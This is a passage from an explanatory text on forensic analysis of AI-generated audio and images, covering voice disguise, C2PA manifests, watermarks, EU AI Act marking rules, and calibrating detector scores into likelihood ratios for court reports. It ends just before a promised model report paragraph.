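This reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts. The main proof assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source, and an account that mixes human and AI posts breaks the second assumption. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a bound for dependent samples, but each extra sample then adds less. Cutting the kitchen recording into 100 pieces would not produce 100 independent samples, and a forger also decides how much to release.

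### Voice disguise in speaker comparison

People have long tried to defeat forensic speaker comparison. Someone making a threatening call may whisper, speak in falsetto, pinch his nose, put on an accent or use an electronic voice changer. Such disguise resembles removing a watermark, because it hides features that point to the caller, while imitating another person resembles forgery.

Comparing a call made in a disguised voice with an ordinary interview may give a low likelihood ratio (LR) even if the same man spoke in both. If the examiner validated the system on undisguised speech, that LR doesn't account for the disguise. The two propositions should be that the known speaker made the call while disguising his voice, or that someone else made it while disguising theirs.

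An examiner who suspects disguise can look for signs of it, such as an accent that comes and goes, or an unusual pitch that disappears when the caller gets angry. Any undisguised stretch of speech is especially useful. In the disguised parts, the examiner can give less weight to the features the disguise changes most. Whispering, for example, leaves no vocal-fold pitch to measure, but habits of timing, hesitation and pronunciation may remain.

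The examiner may also be able to record the known speaker using the same kind of disguise, though he may refuse or deliberately disguise his voice differently. Following the 2021 consensus, a laboratory would test its system on other people disguising their voices in that way. If it can't obtain suitable recordings, it should report that the comparison is inconclusive. The examiner should not treat disguise as a sign of guilt. An anonymous informant may have good reasons to hide his voice, and a sore throat can sound like disguise.

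Software makes deliberate changes to a voice harder to notice because it can alter every second of a recording in the same way, whereas a person faking an accent may slip. Changing the pitch electronically can also interfere with both speaker comparison and watermark detection.

An analyst who suspects someone processed the voice message before it reached the kitchen can proceed in much the same way. The report should describe any signs of tampering in the file or the witnesses' accounts, and the validation should include marked recordings altered in the suspected way.

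## Combining watermarks with signed metadata and provider records

Even if someone has erased the watermark from the cloned voice message, the company whose tool made the voice may have left evidence in a signed record attached to the original file or in a record of the output on its own servers.

### How a signature protects a file

The C2PA standard calls the signed record a manifest. Software that exports a sound file with a manifest goes through four steps:

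1. It computes a hash of the file, a short string (typically 256 bits) that a fixed formula derives from all the data. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash.
2. It puts the hash in the manifest, along with statements such as which program made the file, when, and whether it used a generative model.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce a valid one.
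4. It adds a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular company or device.

To validate the file, as Young and colleagues describe, a reader finds the manifest, checks the signature, looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers and recomputes the hash. If a forger has swapped one word in the recording, the new hash won't match the one in the manifest. Replacing the hash in the manifest would invalidate the signature, and the forger can't sign again in the company's name without its key. Two different files share a 256-bit hash by chance about once in 10<sup>77</sup> comparisons, so the hash comparison needs no threshold or validation study.

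The signer is a weaker point. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone steals a certificate from a device and uses it to sign an AI-generated image as a camera photograph. A reader will reject the image only if somebody has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Keys are harder to protect on an offline phone or camera than in a data centre, so version 2.3 of the standard added a way for certificates to show how secure the signing environment was.

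### How ordinary handling breaks the record

Swapping a word and harmlessly compressing a file both change its hash, so a mismatch doesn't show which one happened. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that re-encoding an image invalidates its hash even if the picture looks the same.

| What happens to a signed file | What a reader finds afterwards |
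|---|---|
| Someone copies it exactly | A valid manifest |
| An app recompresses it and keeps the manifest | An invalid manifest, as after tampering |
| A platform strips the metadata | No manifest |
| Someone takes a screenshot or re-records it | No manifest, or a valid one from the second device |

A file that has lost its manifest looks the same as one that nobody signed. The kitchen recording would lack a provider's manifest whether the voice was synthetic or human, so the missing manifest has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1.

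### Finding a lost record

A watermark that contains an identifier can be used to recover a lost manifest. The provider keeps a copy of each manifest in a database, and the watermark-reading software looks up the identifier there. It then compares the hash in the recovered manifest with a new hash of the file. A match shows that this is the file the provider signed, which can happen when a platform has removed only the metadata. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the content since signing or copied the watermark from another file.

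Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those included a matching hash. They suggest showing only high-confidence results in public tools, but giving forensic investigators access to the weaker ones as well.

The kitchen recording can't pass the hash test, because the second phone created a new file. But the analyst could still use a recovered record to find the provider's original output, if the provider kept it, and line up the two recordings. People don't repeat a sentence with identical timing, so if every syllable and pause matched to within a few milliseconds, the recordings would almost certainly share a source.

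The identifier must be long enough to be unique. A 16-bit message can distinguish model versions but not millions of individual clips. The watermark reader must also recover the identifier correctly. Degradation can corrupt the message while leaving the watermark detectable, as happened to DeltaMark after repeated compression. Unless the message has spare bits for correcting errors, one wrong bit leads to no record or to someone else's record.

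A fingerprint, or soft hash, is a rough summary of an output that the provider computes and stores, so the content itself needs no mark. For example, the summary might record only whether the loudness rises (1) or falls (0) from one moment to the next.

| | Loudness | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Stored output | 3, 5, 4, 6, 2 | 1010 |
| After re-recording | 2.1, 3.0, 2.6, 3.4, 1.7 | 1010 |

The fingerprint stays the same where an ordinary hash would change completely. Apps that recognize a song playing in a café use similar fingerprints, so the method can work on audio played through a loudspeaker with background noise.

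The main difficulty is the size of the database. If unrelated recordings match once in a million comparisons, a search through a billion outputs returns about 1,000 false matches. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the matches. This can make storage much more expensive, because the provider has to keep something the reviewer can look at or listen to. They consider fingerprints useful for investigating serious cases by hand, but not for high-confidence validation.

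### What a provider's log could settle

A log of outputs could show which account generated the disputed sentence, and when. Suppose the voice message reached its first recipient at 18:00.

| What the provider finds | What it suggests about the voice message |
|---|---|
| The same audio, generated from text at 17:40 | The tool almost certainly made the voice |
| The same words, generated at 19:30 | Very little, because anyone could type in words they had just heard |
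| The same audio, after a user uploaded a recording at 17:40 to remove noise | The tool processed the voice, which may still be human |
| Nothing | Very little, unless the log is complete and other tools are ruled out |

A clone made with an open-source model on a laptop would leave no entry in any company's log. Companies' own logs may also be incomplete under the rules they follow. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) makes logging optional for providers who sign it. Those who keep logs must limit them to outputs, give users control over what is kept and for how long, and delete entries that have served their purpose. As soon as a dispute begins, a lawyer who may need a log entry should therefore ask the provider to preserve it.

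### What companies introduced in 2026

Companies that combine manifests and watermarks argue that each makes up for the other's weakness. A manifest can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, whereas a watermark holds little information but is part of the content. In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata*, Simmons and Winograd (2024) made a similar argument about broadcast news clips that people post on social media. Both authors worked for Verance, a watermarking company.

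OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to generated images in 2024. In May 2026, through a partnership with Google, it added the SynthID watermark to images and previewed a public page that checks for both. The pairing should help most with screenshots, which discard the Content Credentials but may leave the watermark readable. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* describes the same pairing for one of Google's own image models. By May 2026, Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*).

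OpenAI's other products have only one layer, as its current list shows.

| OpenAI output | Content Credentials | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Yes | SynthID |
| Audio | No | SynthID |
| PDFs | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT text | No | textGrain, in the EU only |

If an OpenAI tool made the voice in the kitchen recording, there was never a manifest to lose, and everything depends on the watermark.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID's method for text. The method can mark text only where several words would do equally well, so the watermark is sparse in factual passages and hard to detect in short ones. Image files from Claude get Content Credentials instead, which are signed metadata. Because Anthropic mostly uses the two techniques on different kinds of output, one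 usually can't back up the other.

OpenAI has published detection rates for textGrain in the EU's 24 official languages. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts and 42.2% of Romanian ones, before OpenAI strengthened the mark in the weaker languages. At the Romanian rate, finding the mark has a likelihood ratio of about 42, but not finding it has a likelihood ratio of 0.58, which is very weak evidence that the text didn't come from ChatGPT.

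### What EU law requires

Both companies introduced text watermarks to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as the technology permits, with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article sets no minimum rate at which marks must survive compression, re-recording or any other processing.

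The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A voice message from October 2026 could therefore lawfully lack a mark if one of these older systems produced it.

The code of practice gives companies a standard way to show compliance. According to the European Commission, signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

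The code generally requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for audio, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. A provider may use a single technique if it can prove that this works at least as well. OpenAI uses only one layer for audio, so it would have to rely on that exception for formats that can carry metadata, such as MP3.

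Providers must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. The code lists typical changes that marks should withstand as far as technically feasible, including compression, changes of pitch and speed, and audio playback and recording. Providers must also test their marks against deliberate removal and copying. They may use internal benchmarks until recognized ones exist. The code sets no minimum detection rate.

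A provider's layers have to meet these requirements together, not each one separately. Combining them does not help with a re-recorded voice, because only the watermark can have survived. An analyst relying on a provider's tests should therefore ask for the results on playback and recording, not a combined figure for all changes.

Detectors must be free for most users, and each result must indicate, as far as feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. A user can request a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the submitted file, which would let an analyst prove later which file the detector examined. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a way to direct a query to the right company's detector. Providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as police, journalists and researchers, but the code's examples don't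 include private examiners working for defendants.

The code treats passive detectors as an optional extra, because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

### Do two layers add up?

Suppose a provider puts a manifest and a watermark on 1,000 clips, and by the time somebody checks them, 500 have lost the manifest and 200 have lost the watermark. If the losses are independent, about 10% of the clips (50% × 20%) have lost both. But if the 200 clips without a watermark are the ones people re-recorded, and re-recording also removed their manifests, 20% have lost both.

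| Clips with | Independent losses | Losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Both marks | 400 | 500 |
| Only the watermark | 400 | 300 |
| Only the manifest | 100 | 0 |
| Neither | 100 | 200 |

The watermark alone would cover 800 clips. Adding the manifest raises this to 900 if watermark and manifest losses are independent, but leaves it at 800 if every clip that loses its watermark also loses its manifest.

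Let *p*(*c*) be the share of clips that go through channel *c*, and *m*(*c*) and *w*(*c*) the shares of manifests and watermarks that this channel removes. If the two losses are independent within each channel, the share of clips that lose both is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c*)*m*(*c*)*w*(*c*).

Multiplying the overall loss rates underestimates how often the manifest and watermark are both lost when the channels that remove manifests also tend to remove watermarks. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, such as when a platform strips the metadata but barely changes the picture.

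In this example, re-recording always removes both marks, so if an analyst knows that a file is a re-recording and finds neither mark, the correct likelihood ratio (LR) is 1. The missing marks are not evidence for or against this provider's tool. An analyst who assumed independent losses and no false positives would wrongly report an LR of 0.10, or ten to one against the tool.

Two positive results can also be less independent than they seem. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that the tool correctly adds both a manifest and a watermark. As with forged marks, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on how often people do this, not on the readers' error rates. A manifest that shows which area changed can expose the trick, whereas a watermark reader might report only that AI was involved.

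### When the layers disagree

Checking the watermark as well as the signed metadata can expose a misleading manifest. C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI. Nemecek and colleagues watermarked 500 AI-generated images, then signed them with a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo editor. When they submitted one to the public Content Credentials checker, it displayed the image as human-edited. The only warning was that it didn't recognize the researchers' certificate.

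The watermark reader still identified all 500 files as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues therefore proposed flagging any file that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. This rule caught every misleading manifest, even after JPEG compression, slight cropping and a simulated screenshot.

That perfect score depended on a strong watermark and mild changes. If the watermark had not survived, only the misleading manifest would have remained. The test also included no genuine photographs, so it can't measure how often the rule would flag one retouched with an AI tool.

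The layers can also disagree without any deception, for example, when the second phone signs its recording of a watermarked voice. An analyst who finds a conflict should reconstruct the file's history before suspecting fraud.

### Unmarked content, privacy and honest users

As marks become common, people may assume that unmarked content was made by humans. To prevent this, OpenAI's checking page draws no conclusion when it finds nothing. That helps people who use the page, but not those who only see a post without a label. Young and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, distrusting genuine content because it has no record. For example, a witness filming human rights abuses may not have a phone that signs its recordings. Young and colleagues recommend media literacy work and research into how platforms should display results, which so far are displayed inconsistently.

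Marking also raises privacy concerns, because a signed record could identify a photographer or a confidential source, and a log could reveal what people created. Providers reply that marks need not identify anyone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say theirs contain no information about the user. The code requires detectors to delete submitted files immediately after the check, and Microsoft has released a prototype for signing content without revealing the signer's identity. These are good answers, but in a dispute like the kitchen case, a record that reveals less about the user is also less useful for establishing who made the clone.

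Marking may also burden honest users more than forgers, who can switch to an open-source model without a watermark. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that Claude's watermark has no visible label and that users can't turn it off. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it will get a watermarked text, because Claude chose every word. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves little or nothing to detect, and that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. This protects the essay's author only if the teacher or employer who sees the result understands that Claude could have been involved without writing the original essay.

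Limiting the marks would reduce the burden but leave more text unmarked. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and lets business customers who use its models in their own software decide whether to mark the output. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict it by region. Even so, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably mark their text if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

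## Turning a score into a likelihood ratio and reporting it

A provider's checking page gives the analyst a verdict, and a passive detector gives a number. A court needs to know how much more probable that result is under one proposition than under the other. The calculation is short, but a mistake in it can make a nearly worthless result look like strong evidence.

### One detection, two likelihood ratios

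Suppose a recording has been through the neural codec EnCodec eight times, and the AudioSeal reader finds a watermark in it. The propositions are that AudioSeal marked the speech and that it did not. Lee and colleagues found that after this treatment the reader flagged 82.3% of marked answers and 75.3% of unmarked ones. The likelihood ratios (LRs) are therefore

- mark found: 82.3/75.3 = 1.09
- no mark found: 17.7/24.7 = 0.72.

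Lee and colleagues set the reader's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. An analyst who relied on that rate would divide 82.3% by 1% and report an LR of 82 for the same detection. Starting from even odds, an LR of 82 gives a 99% probability that the speech is marked, while an LR of 1.09 gives 52%.

In a well-calibrated set of likelihood ratios, a value of 10 occurs about ten times as often when the first proposition is true as when the second is. The analyst's value of 82 occurs in 82.3% of marked recordings and 75.3% of unmarked ones. That is only 1.09 times as often, so calibration replaces the 82 with 1.09.

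### Calibrating a continuous score

An analyst can calibrate a yes-or-no verdict by counting test results. To calibrate a score, the analyst has to fit a statistical model to the test scores, because a score can take any value and few test recordings will have exactly the same score as the disputed recording.

A simple model illustrated in Morrison and colleagues' 2020 chapter on speaker comparison works the same way for synthetic speech. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve under each proposition, with averages *μ*<sub>S</sub> for synthetic speech and *μ*<sub>H</sub> for human speech and the same variance *σ*². The LR is the height of the synthetic curve at the observed score divided by the height of the human curve there. If the averages are 0.5 and −1.5 and the variance is 1, a score of 0.5 has an LR of 0.399/0.054, or about 7.4.

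With these curves, the natural logarithm of the LR is a straight line:

ln LR = *a* + *b* × score, where *b* = (*μ*<sub>S</sub> − *μ*<sub>H</sub>)/*σ*² and *a* = −*b*(*μ*<sub>S</sub> + *μ*<sub>H</sub>)/2.

Adjusting *a* corrects LRs that are all too high or all too low, and adjusting *b* corrects LRs that are too far from 1 or too close to it. A change of channel can require both. The first row below uses the chapter's figures, and the other two are made up.

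| Condition | *μ*<sub>S</sub> | *μ*<sub>H</sub> | *a* | *b* | LR for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Channel weakens the traces | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Channel raises all scores | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.625 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

In the last row, a score of 0.5 supports human speech, because it is now low even for a human recording. An analyst who still used the first row's formula would report an LR of 7.4 in favour of synthetic speech.

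Practitioners usually estimate *a* and *b* by logistic regression, which still works when the scores don't follow bell curves. A higher score should never give a lower LR, and a straight line with a positive slope ensures this. Because there are only two values to estimate, calibration needs far less data than training the detector did. But the calibration recordings must resemble the disputed one. Morrison and colleagues cite experiments in which speaker comparison worked better when the calibration recordings matched the test recordings in length or noise.

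### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

To find out whether a set of LRs is any good, the analyst computes them for test recordings of known origin and gives each one a penalty. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is the average penalty:

*C*<sub>llr</sub> = ½ [ (1/*N*<sub>1</sub>) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR<sub>*i*</sub>) + (1/*N*<sub>2</sub>) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR<sub>*j*</sub>) ].

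The first sum covers the *N*<sub>1</sub> test recordings for which the first proposition is true, and the second sum covers the *N*<sub>2</sub> recordings for which the second is true. Each group has equal weight, whatever its size. The penalty is largest for strong evidence in favor of the wrong proposition. If the first proposition is true, the penalty is 0.014 for an LR of 100, 1 for an LR of 1, and 6.7 for an LR of 1/100.

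For AudioSeal after eight passes through EnCodec, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of its group | Penalty, assuming 1% false positives | Penalty after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, mark found | 82.3% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Marked, none found | 17.7% | 2.72 | 1.26 |
| Unmarked, mark found | 75.3% | 6.38 | 1.07 |
| Unmarked, none found | 24.7% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| **Cllr** | | **2.68** | **0.995** |

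The analyst who assumes 1% false positives gets a Cllr of about 2.7. Unmarked recordings with an LR of 82 account for 2.4 of that. Recalibration brings the Cllr down to 0.995, barely better than giving every recording an LR of 1. It stops the analyst from overstating the remaining evidence but doesn't recover any of the lost watermark.

### Why the only limit is 1

A system that always gives an LR of 1 provides no information. Every penalty is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1, so its Cllr is 1. In the 2021 consensus, Morrison and colleagues conclude that a Cllr of 1 is the only threshold with a logical justification.

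A stricter limit, such as 0.5, would exclude weak evidence even if its strength were stated correctly. The consensus treats this as a form of the "defense attorney's fallacy", which is dismissing evidence because it would not settle the case alone.

This argument shows that weak evidence can be valid, but not that a court must hear it. A judge could reasonably decide that an LR of 1.09 isn't worth the time or the risk of confusing a jury. A Cllr of 0.995 is too close to 1 to count as a clear pass. It was calculated from 600 recordings of each kind, and the LRs were recalibrated on those same recordings, so it could exceed 1 on new ones.

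### How to read a Tippett plot

A single average can hide errors, so the consensus recommends publishing a Tippett plot as well. The horizontal axis shows the LR on a logarithmic scale, with 1 at the centre. One curve rises to the right and gives the share of synthetic recordings with that LR or a lower one. The other rises to the left and gives the share of human recordings with that LR or a higher one. For the clean recordings in the calibration example, the curves would pass through these points:

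| LR | Synthetic recordings with this LR or lower | Human recordings with this LR or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1/10 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% |

At an LR of 1, the heights of the curves show how often the evidence was misleading. Here, the LR favoured human speech for 16% of synthetic recordings and synthetic speech for 16% of human recordings. A good system's curves are far apart and rise gently. If both curves lie too far to the right, the LRs are all too high.

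The plot also allows a quick check for overstated evidence. In a well-calibrated system, at most 1 in *k* human recordings can have an LR of *k* or more, because such values must be at least *k* times as common among synthetic recordings, where their share can't exceed 100%. The table passes this check, since 1.6% of human recordings have an LR of 10 or more and the limit is 10%. The analyst who assumed 1% false positives for AudioSeal fails it badly, because 75.3% of unmarked recordings get an LR of 82 and the limit is 1.2%.

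Each curve ends at the most extreme LR in the test, so readers can compare the LR in the case with the range of LRs in the test. The plot can't show rare errors if the test was small. With 50 human recordings, the smallest share their curve can show is 2%.

### A missing mark is weaker evidence than a detection

When the false positive rate is low, finding a watermark is usually much stronger evidence than not finding one. Juvela measured how often AudioSeal's mark survived when the reader's threshold gave 1% false positives for each channel. The LRs in the table's middle columns compare AudioSeal-marked speech with unmarked speech. The last two columns compare AI speech in general with human speech, assuming 30% of AI speech has the mark.

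| Channel | Marks found | LR if found | LR if not found | LR if found, 30% marked | LR if not found, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | near 0 | 31 | 0.70 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 62.7% | 63 | 0.38 | 20 | 0.81 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 2.2 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

After EnCodec, detecting a mark favours marked speech by 63 to 1, but failing to detect one favours unmarked speech by only 2.7 to 1. After SpeechTokenizer, failing to detect a mark is almost no evidence. The "near 0" for untouched files is not exactly zero. Juvela tested 1,000 marked recordings and missed none, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

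The last two columns follow from a simple average. If a share *m* of AI speech has the mark, then

LR for AI speech = *m* × (LR for marked speech) + (1 − *m*) × 1,

because unmarked AI speech triggers the reader as rarely as human speech does. If 30% of AI speech is marked, a missing mark can't have an LR below 0.70, however robust the watermark is. Someone who submits a perfect copy to a reader and finds nothing has therefore learned little about whether a person spoke the words.

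Forgery limits the value of a detection in a similar way. If a share *φ* of recordings from other sources have a forged mark that the reader can find, the denominator is at least *φ*. The numerator is at most 1, so the LR for a detection can't exceed 1/*φ*. If *φ* is 1 in 50, the limit is 50. For an untouched file the LR would be about 34, because the reader's false positives also add to the denominator.

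### What re-recording does to a detector's evidence

The same method works for a passive detector. Müller and colleagues tested W2V2-AASIST on fakes from the speech generator Bark, before and after re-recording.

| | Original files | Re-recorded files |
|---|---|---|
| Bark fakes flagged | 82.6% | 40.7% |
| Genuine recordings flagged | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| LR for a flag | 49 | 18 |
| LR for no flag | 0.18 | 0.61 |
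| Cllr with these LRs | 0.41 | 0.82 |

After re-recording, a flag is still 18 times as likely for synthetic speech as for genuine speech, but a missing flag is only 1.6 times as likely for genuine speech as for synthetic, down from 5.6 times before re-recording.

An analyst who applied the LRs for original files to the re-recorded ones would get a Cllr of 0.996. That is just under the limit of 1, although both LRs are wrong by a factor of about three. The consensus warns that a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee good calibration. Here a Tippett plot would reveal the problem by showing 59% of the fakes at an LR of 0.18 or lower, where a well-calibrated system could have at most 18%.

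The LRs also depend on the generator and the devices. For the other three generators in the test, the LR for a flag after re-recording was between 23 and 29, and the LR for no flag was between 0.34 and 0.48. All these figures are averages over many loudspeakers and microphones. Detection tended to be worse on poorer recordings (the correlation between accuracy and listeners' quality ratings was 0.42), so an LR of 18 could be too high for a poor recording made in a kitchen.

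### Published likelihood ratios for synthetic media

A few researchers have built systems that output likelihood ratios for synthetic speech or images, but none has yet validated one for a file like the kitchen recording.

Yang and colleagues computed a likelihood ratio for each vowel from separate models of the speaker's genuine and cloned speech. The vowel in "book" had a Cllr between 0.21 and 0.44 for the six speakers, while long-term pitch never did better than 0.86. When two sets of genuine recordings of the same speaker were compared, the vowel's Cllr was between 0.51 and 0.71, so differences between sessions may again explain part of the result.

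Yang and colleagues describe Cllr values below 0.4 as good and above 0.6 as weak. These labels help compare features, but they are not grounds for rejecting one. They also note that their method isn't a complete LR system for use in court. The method needs several hundred vowels, or about ten minutes of disputed speech, so it could not assess a five-second sentence.

Negroni and colleagues trained five small detectors, one for each known trace of synthesis, calibrated their scores into LRs and added the logarithms. This assumes that the traces are independent given whether the speech is synthetic. The best version had an EER of 19.76% and a Cllr of 0.638. They tried four sets of calibration recordings, and only one gave a Cllr below 1. That set came from the same benchmark as the test set and included some of the same generators.

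The combined system worked with only 50 calibration recordings per class, so the choice of recordings mattered more than their number. Negroni and colleagues did not test the effects of degradation. On celebrity recordings made in everyday conditions, the detector for overly smooth spectra gave genuine speech a slightly higher average likelihood ratio than fakes.

To show how their method can expose a shortcut, they also added a sixth detector that measured only the lengths of silences, a known quirk of the benchmark. The EER fell to about 12%, and for one generator the average log-likelihood ratio exceeded 2, which corresponds to an LR above 7. The result also shows that calibration can't separate a real trace of synthesis from a quirk that the calibration and test recordings share.

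*Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* describes a system that measures how similar two images are and estimates how often that similarity occurs in pairs of real images and in pairs of one real and one fake. The study reports an EER of 0.0192 and a Cllr that fell from 0.0202 to 0.0128 after calibration. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an EER of 1.92% would normally imply a Cllr of at least 0.038, twice the EER, even with ideal calibration. The system's use of similarity scores is also a concern. Morrison and colleagues argue that such scores don't account for how typical the features are, and that calibration can't correct this.

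### What ENFSI and ISO expect of a report

ENFSI, a network of European forensic laboratories, published a general guideline for forensic reports that evaluate evidence, with worked cases and a template for auditing (ENFSI, 2015). *A Primer for Legal Practitioners* (ENFSI, 2016) introduces the guideline to lawyers.

NIST, the US standards institute, quotes the guideline's two conditions for such a report. Someone with the authority to request an examination or comparison must have requested one, and the practitioner must be evaluating the findings against specific competing propositions. The practitioner uses an LR to assess the strength of the findings and does not give an opinion on which proposition is true. For the kitchen recording, the analyst may therefore report an LR of 8 but may not say that the voice is "probably fake".

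Part 4 of ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), sets requirements for interpretation in all forensic disciplines. It covers opinions based on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models, so it applies both to an analyst who listens for odd vowels and to one who runs a detector. It also distinguishes investigative from evaluative interpretation. Using a detector's score to decide whether to look for the original voice message is investigative, while telling a court how strongly the score supports one of two propositions is evaluative.

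The ISO standard allows categorical opinions and explanations as well as LRs, and opinions can be in numbers or words, so a report could comply without a numerical LR. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) explains how to comply using LRs from methods that practitioners have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. This option is stricter, and it is better for a detector because nobody can judge by intuition what a raw score means. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has separate guidance on interpretation, which also applies to practitioners who don't consider themselves expert witnesses.

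### Putting the number into words

Many laboratories translate LRs into phrases. SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis, traces the practice to Ian Evett, who in 1987 proposed calling support for a proposition limited, moderate, strong or very strong. ENFSI and a British association later adopted similar scales.

A verbal scale keeps experts from using "strong" to mean different things, but it also discards information. Suppose a laboratory uses "limited" for LRs from 1 to 10 and "moderate" for LRs from 10 to 100. An AudioSeal detection with an LR of 1.09 would get the same word as evidence with an LR of 9, while LRs of 9.9 and 10.1 would get different words. The Bark detector's flag would be "moderate" both before and after re-recording, even though re-recording reduces its LR from 49 to 18.

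Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, suggest ways to avoid misunderstandings. For a provenance check, it makes sense to give the number first, add the verbal phrase if the laboratory requires one, and print the whole scale in the report. The phrase should always name both propositions, as in "moderate support for synthetic speech rather than the politician's own speech". "Moderate evidence of a deepfake" is incomplete because it leaves out the alternative.

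### When to report "inconclusive"

Analysts use "inconclusive" for several situations that a court needs to distinguish.

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| The validation was adequate and the LR is close to 1 | The LR, with a statement that the test hardly helps to choose between the propositions |
| The validation was adequate and the LR is weak, such as 3 | The LR, because weak evidence can still add to other evidence |
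| No suitable test recordings exist, or the LRs are poorly calibrated | No LR, because the analyst can't determine what the result means |
| The LR lies far outside the range seen in validation | No LR until the analyst has looked for a mistake |

Only the last two results are inconclusive in the sense that the analyst can't evaluate them. An analyst who stops for lack of suitable data or good calibration should not replace the missing likelihood ratio with a personal impression of the voice.

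When a detector can return "inconclusive", that verdict may also be evidence. In a hypothetical test, a detector returns it for 30% of synthetic recordings and 10% of human ones. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of synthetic speech, and an analyst who treated it as no result would discard that evidence.

### Will a court understand the number?

Critics often object that lay people misread LRs. If an expert reports an LR of 18 for a flag, a juror may conclude that the recording is 18 times more likely to be fake than genuine. That would be correct only if the odds were even before the test.

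The risk is real, and research has not settled which way of presenting LRs works best. Withholding the LR doesn't remove it, however. A percentage such as "86% fake" is easier to understand, but it may depend on someone's unstated prior odds.

Giving the counts behind the LR may help the court. For the re-recorded Bark fakes, an expert could explain that the detector would flag about 23 of 1,000 genuine recordings and 407 of 1,000 such fakes, so it would miss more than half of the fakes. The expert should add that these counts don't show how many of the recordings that reach the court are fake.

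### How certain is the likelihood ratio?

Another objection is that an LR looks precise but comes from a limited test. After eight passes through the neural codec Mimi, Redwing, the watermark in the codes, was detected in 80.7% of marked answers and 0.5% of unmarked ones, which gives an LR of about 160. But Lee and colleagues point out that 0.5% is only three of 600 answers, and that the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 1.5%. The LR could therefore be anywhere from about 54 to 400.

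AudioSeal's LR after EnCodec is known much more precisely, with a rough 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.16, because both groups contain hundreds of detections. Rare false positives make an LR high but also hard to estimate.

Some forensic statisticians want an interval beside each LR, while others prefer a single value that already accounts for the uncertainty. An analyst can meet both concerns by reporting a cautious value with the counts and range. A laboratory can also cap its LRs at what the test data can support, as the deepfake image study did.

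An interval of this kind covers only chance variation among the test recordings. Uncertainty about the channel can matter far more. Suppose a file has either had no processing since generation or been through EnCodec eight times, and both histories are equally likely. AudioSeal's reader flags 100% of marked answers and 0.7% of unmarked ones in the first case, and 82.3% and 75.3% in the second. The analyst should average the rates before dividing:

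LR for a detection = (100 + 82.3)/(0.7 + 75.3) = 2.4.

Averaging the two LRs, 143 and 1.09, would give 72, which is 30 times too high. The calculation also assumes that the file's history doesn't depend on whether the speech was marked. If the analyst can't assign probabilities to the possible histories, the report should give the LR for each one.

Uncertain error rates don't justify reporting only a verdict such as "synthetic", because a verdict depends on the same error rates without showing them.

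### A model paragraph for the kitchen recording

The next paragraph uses the made-up detector that flagged 8% of genuine recordings and 12% to 88% of fakes, depending on which of five generators made them. The numbers of test files and the watermark results are also invented.

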